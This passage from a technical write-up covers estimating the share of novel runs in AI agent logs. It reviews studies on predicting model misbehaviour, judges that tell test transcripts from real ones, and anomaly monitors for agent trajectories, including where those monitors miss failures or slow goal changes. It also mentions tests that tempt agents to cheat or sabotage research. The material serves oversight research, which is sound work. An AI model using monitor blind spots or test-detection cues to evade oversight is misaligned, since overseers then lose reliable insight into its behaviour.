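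Comparing opening requests helps separate changes in the users from changes in the agent, because those requests arrive before the agent has acted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) separated the two another way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave, they took real conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply, then did the same with GPT-5.4's own conversations. Switching the conversations changed the predicted rate of any kind of misbehaviour by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest prediction errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. These were chat conversations, and a model has much more influence over its later inputs in an agent run with hundreds of tool calls.

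### Recent data or more data

New kinds of task appear and old ones become less common. Anthropic says Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They had sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better predictions.

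Averaging over more weeks reduces the standard error but increases the lag behind the current share. In a simple model, one week of data gives a standard error of σ, and α moves steadily by d points a week. An average over w weeks then has a standard error of σ/√w and a lag of d · (w − 1)/2. The table uses a σ of 1 percentage point and a d of 0.3 points. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the squared lag.

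| Weeks of data | Standard error | Lag | Total error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Three weeks is best here, but the operator doesn't know d in advance. A long window also hides sudden changes. If a new kind of task makes up 4% of this week's runs, it makes up only 0.5% of an eight-week sample with equal traffic each week. The long-window figure is still a correct average for those eight weeks, so the operator can report it next to the latest week's figure.

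### Substitutes for the training data

Without the model's training data, operators can use another reference sample, but α then answers a different question.

| Reference sample | Inputs that count as novel |
|---|---|
| Training data | Those unlike anything the model learned from |
| Evaluation logs | Those unlike anything in the tests |
| Last quarter's traffic | Those that are new since last quarter |

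Using earlier traffic as the baseline hides old problems, because any task that was already common counts as familiar, even if the agent has always handled it badly. Evaluation logs usually have the opposite fault and make ordinary requests look novel. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious differences in format, such as exam-style questions. If we treat "looks like a test" as passing a flagging rule, the lower bound on α is 1 − 0.054/0.989, or about 95%, so an estimator would count nearly all the traffic as novel, including everyday requests that the model handles well.

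Laboratories have begun to publish how well a judge, usually a language model, can tell test transcripts from real ones when it sees one of each. These results also give a lower bound on α if the test transcripts are the reference sample. With probability 1 − α, the real transcript comes from the same source as the test transcript, so a judge who sees them in random order can only guess and is right half the time. Even if the judge is always right about the rest, its accuracy can't exceed (1 − α)/2 + α. Therefore

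α ≥ 2 · accuracy − 1.

Two studies compared simulated coding tasks with real Claude Code sessions. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used tests that tempt an agent to cheat on a programming task. A judge compared each test with a real session. At first another AI model invented the whole setting, and the judge mistook the test for the real session in 4.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 32.8% when that model could copy real instructions, tools and code. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took tasks from real sessions at the UK AI Security Institute and reran them in a simulated setting.

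| Test transcripts | Judge's accuracy | Lower bound on α |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheating tests, invented setting | 95.4% | 91% |
| Cheating tests, real materials | 67.2% | 34% |
| Ordinary tasks, simulated setting | 62% (best judge) | 24% |

These bounds ignore sampling error, which could be large. The first two rows are based on about 25 real sessions, all from one researcher. In the third row, most judges did worse than chance. The best judge's 62% may partly reflect which model wrote the transcripts, because the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's test transcripts were its own. All the judges still rated tests of whether an agent would sabotage research as more test-like than real sessions, so a realistic setting isn't enough to make a test look real if the task is unusual.

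Low accuracy doesn't prove that α is small, because the judge may be weak. *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges tend to favour whichever transcript comes second. Even after correcting for this bias, the comparisons often made tests look more realistic than the same judges' direct ratings did.

Public chat logs are another possible substitute, but they contain little agent use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often newer OpenAI models would misbehave. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

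None of these studies estimates α, and nobody appears to have published a use of mixture-proportion estimation to measure the novel share in agent or chatbot logs. The closest published uses estimate proportions in other mixtures. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) estimates what fraction of a dataset a model saw in training, using synthetic examples as the reference sample. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a text carries a hidden statistical mark left by a language model. That is easier than estimating α in one respect, because the scores of unmarked text follow a known distribution, whereas nobody knows the distribution of familiar agent runs.

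### Failure, anomaly and novelty

Several monitors published in 2026 raise alarms during or after an agent's run, but they detect mistakes or odd behaviour rather than novelty. A run can be a failure (it doesn't achieve its task), an anomaly (some of its steps don't fit) or novel (it comes from outside the reference distribution), and any of these can occur without the others.

| Run by a coding agent | Novel | Anomalous | Failed |
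|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug in a language that was absent from the tests | Yes | No | No |
| Reads the same file twice, then finishes a routine task | No | Yes | No |
| Follows the usual steps but reports a wrong total | No | No | Yes |
| Repeats a failing command 30 times, as it did in testing | No | Yes | Yes |

**Trajectory Guard** detects plans that don't suit the task or are incoherent. Advani trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs to match each task with its own sequence of steps and to reconstruct normal sequences. A bad match or a poor reconstruction raises the anomaly score. On two sets of runs with errors inserted by GPT-5, the F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94. It caught 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections of failures and attacks, but those collections had no normal runs, so these results don't measure false alarms.

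About half of the runs in the first of the two GPT-5 tests were faulty. Precision was 90% and recall 86%, which implies that the monitor wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the runs without faults. If only 1% of runs were faulty, about one alarm in 12 would be real. The monitor also did worse on long runs, with an F1 score of 0.87 for runs of 11 or more steps, compared with 0.96 for runs of two to five.

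TrajAD is a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 60,000 labelled agent runs, half of them with an inserted error. It detects three kinds of error: failing the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. On held-out runs, it had a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 82.9%. It identified both the faulty step and the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models without fine-tuning.

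One of its tests shows the difference between anomaly and novelty. The researchers left all tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated world out of training, then tested the monitor on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% it scored when training included them. To score that high, the monitor had to pass most of the normal runs, whereas a novelty detector should have flagged all of them because they came from an unseen domain.

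**One-class monitors** learn only from healthy runs. Dubey trained one to predict measurements of the agent's next step, such as which tool it uses and how long the output is. The monitor converts each prediction error into a surprise score, z, and adds these up with a method from quality control called CUSUM:

S = max(0, previous S + z − κ).

The constant κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 4. A single surprise of 3 raises S from 0 to 2.5, and S falls back to 0 if the next steps are ordinary. But if every step has a surprise of 1.5, S rises by 1 each time and passes the threshold on the fifth step. The method therefore catches small changes that persist, though in Dubey's tests it still missed very slow goal changes.

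Dubey sets the threshold from the highest value of S in each healthy run, which controls the false alarm rate per run. If the threshold instead allowed a 1% false alarm rate per step, 18% of healthy runs with 20 independent steps would have at least one false alarm.

Across nine sets of real runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself. It caught at most 20% of runs in which a tool returned the wrong document, because the agent's behaviour still looked normal. On one set of tasks, simple checks caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, by recalculating totals and confirming that the agent had made every required tool call. The monitor caught 54% of those failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs.

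A mixture-proportion estimator could estimate α from these monitors' scores, but the estimate would probably be too low because novel runs that go smoothly would often score like familiar ones.

### A weekly report, worked through

Suppose an operator wants to know what share of a coding agent's runs fall outside the uses its developers tested. The following design treats each whole run as one input (all the numbers are invented).

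1. **Draw the deployment sample.** Each week, the operator draws 12,000 runs at random from that week's log. They use 2,000 for training and keep 10,000 for measurement.
2. **Audit.** A reviewer checks 400 of the 10,000, chosen at random, against a written list of tested uses, without seeing their anomaly scores. This week, 32 are outside the list.
3. **Build the reference sample.** The operator collects 4,000 runs that reviewers found to be on the list in the previous 11 audits, all from the current version of the agent. Half are for training and half for measurement.
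4. **Fix the flagging rule.** The operator trains a classifier on the training halves and sets the alarm threshold before looking at the rest of the data. The rule then flags 40 of the 2,000 reference runs and 900 of the 10,000 deployment runs, including 28 of the 32 that the reviewer found to be novel.

The audit gives an exact 95% interval for α of 5.5% to 11.1%. Comparing the two samples gives a lower bound. The margins are 3.04 points for the reference sample and 1.36 for the deployment sample, so the bound is

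1 − (0.91 + 0.0136) / (0.98 − 0.0304) = 0.027.

Best Bin Estimation chooses a group with 1,500 of the 2,000 reference runs and 6,975 of the 10,000 deployment runs. Its estimate is 1 − 0.6975/0.75, or 7.0%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

| Quantity | Result | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Novel share, from the audit | 8.0% | Estimate |
| Interval for the novel share | 5.5% to 11.1% | Guaranteed if the labels are right |
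| Minimum from comparing the samples | 2.7% | Guaranteed if familiar runs haven't changed |
| Novel share, from Best Bin | 7.0% | Estimate, tends to be too low |
| Recall of the flagging rule | 88% | Estimate |
| Minimum recall | 73% | Guaranteed for this week's novel runs if the labels are right |
| False alarm rate | 2.0% | Estimate |
| Maximum false alarm rate | 2.6% | Guaranteed if familiar runs haven't changed |

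Each guarantee holds with 95% confidence on its own, so over a year of weekly reports, two or three of the audit intervals could miss the true share. To have 95% confidence in all 52 intervals at once, the operator would have to lower the error probability of each to about 0.1%, which would make the intervals wider.

The operator should lead the report with the audit interval: "Between 5.5% and 11.1% of this week's runs were outside the tested uses." That interval stays valid even when a new version of the agent makes the old runs useless for comparison. Similar runs from one user don't invalidate it either, because the audit draws runs at random from the log, as long as the claim is only about that week.

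The unlabelled comparison gives a weaker lower bound than the 400 labels, but the operator can repeat it every day and send the highest-scoring runs to a reviewer. The operator can also check the two estimates against each other. If Best Bin gave 30% while the audit interval stayed below 12%, it would probably mean that the familiar runs had changed or that the reviewer was missing many novel ones.

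An audit of 400 runs can miss a rare new kind of task. A kind has to make up about 0.75% of runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Williams and colleagues did a similar calculation for an automated search of about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found, with 95% confidence, that the search would detect any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search never misses one that appears ten times or more. Their evidence for the second assumption is that the search found one fairly common misbehaviour in a test on older data.
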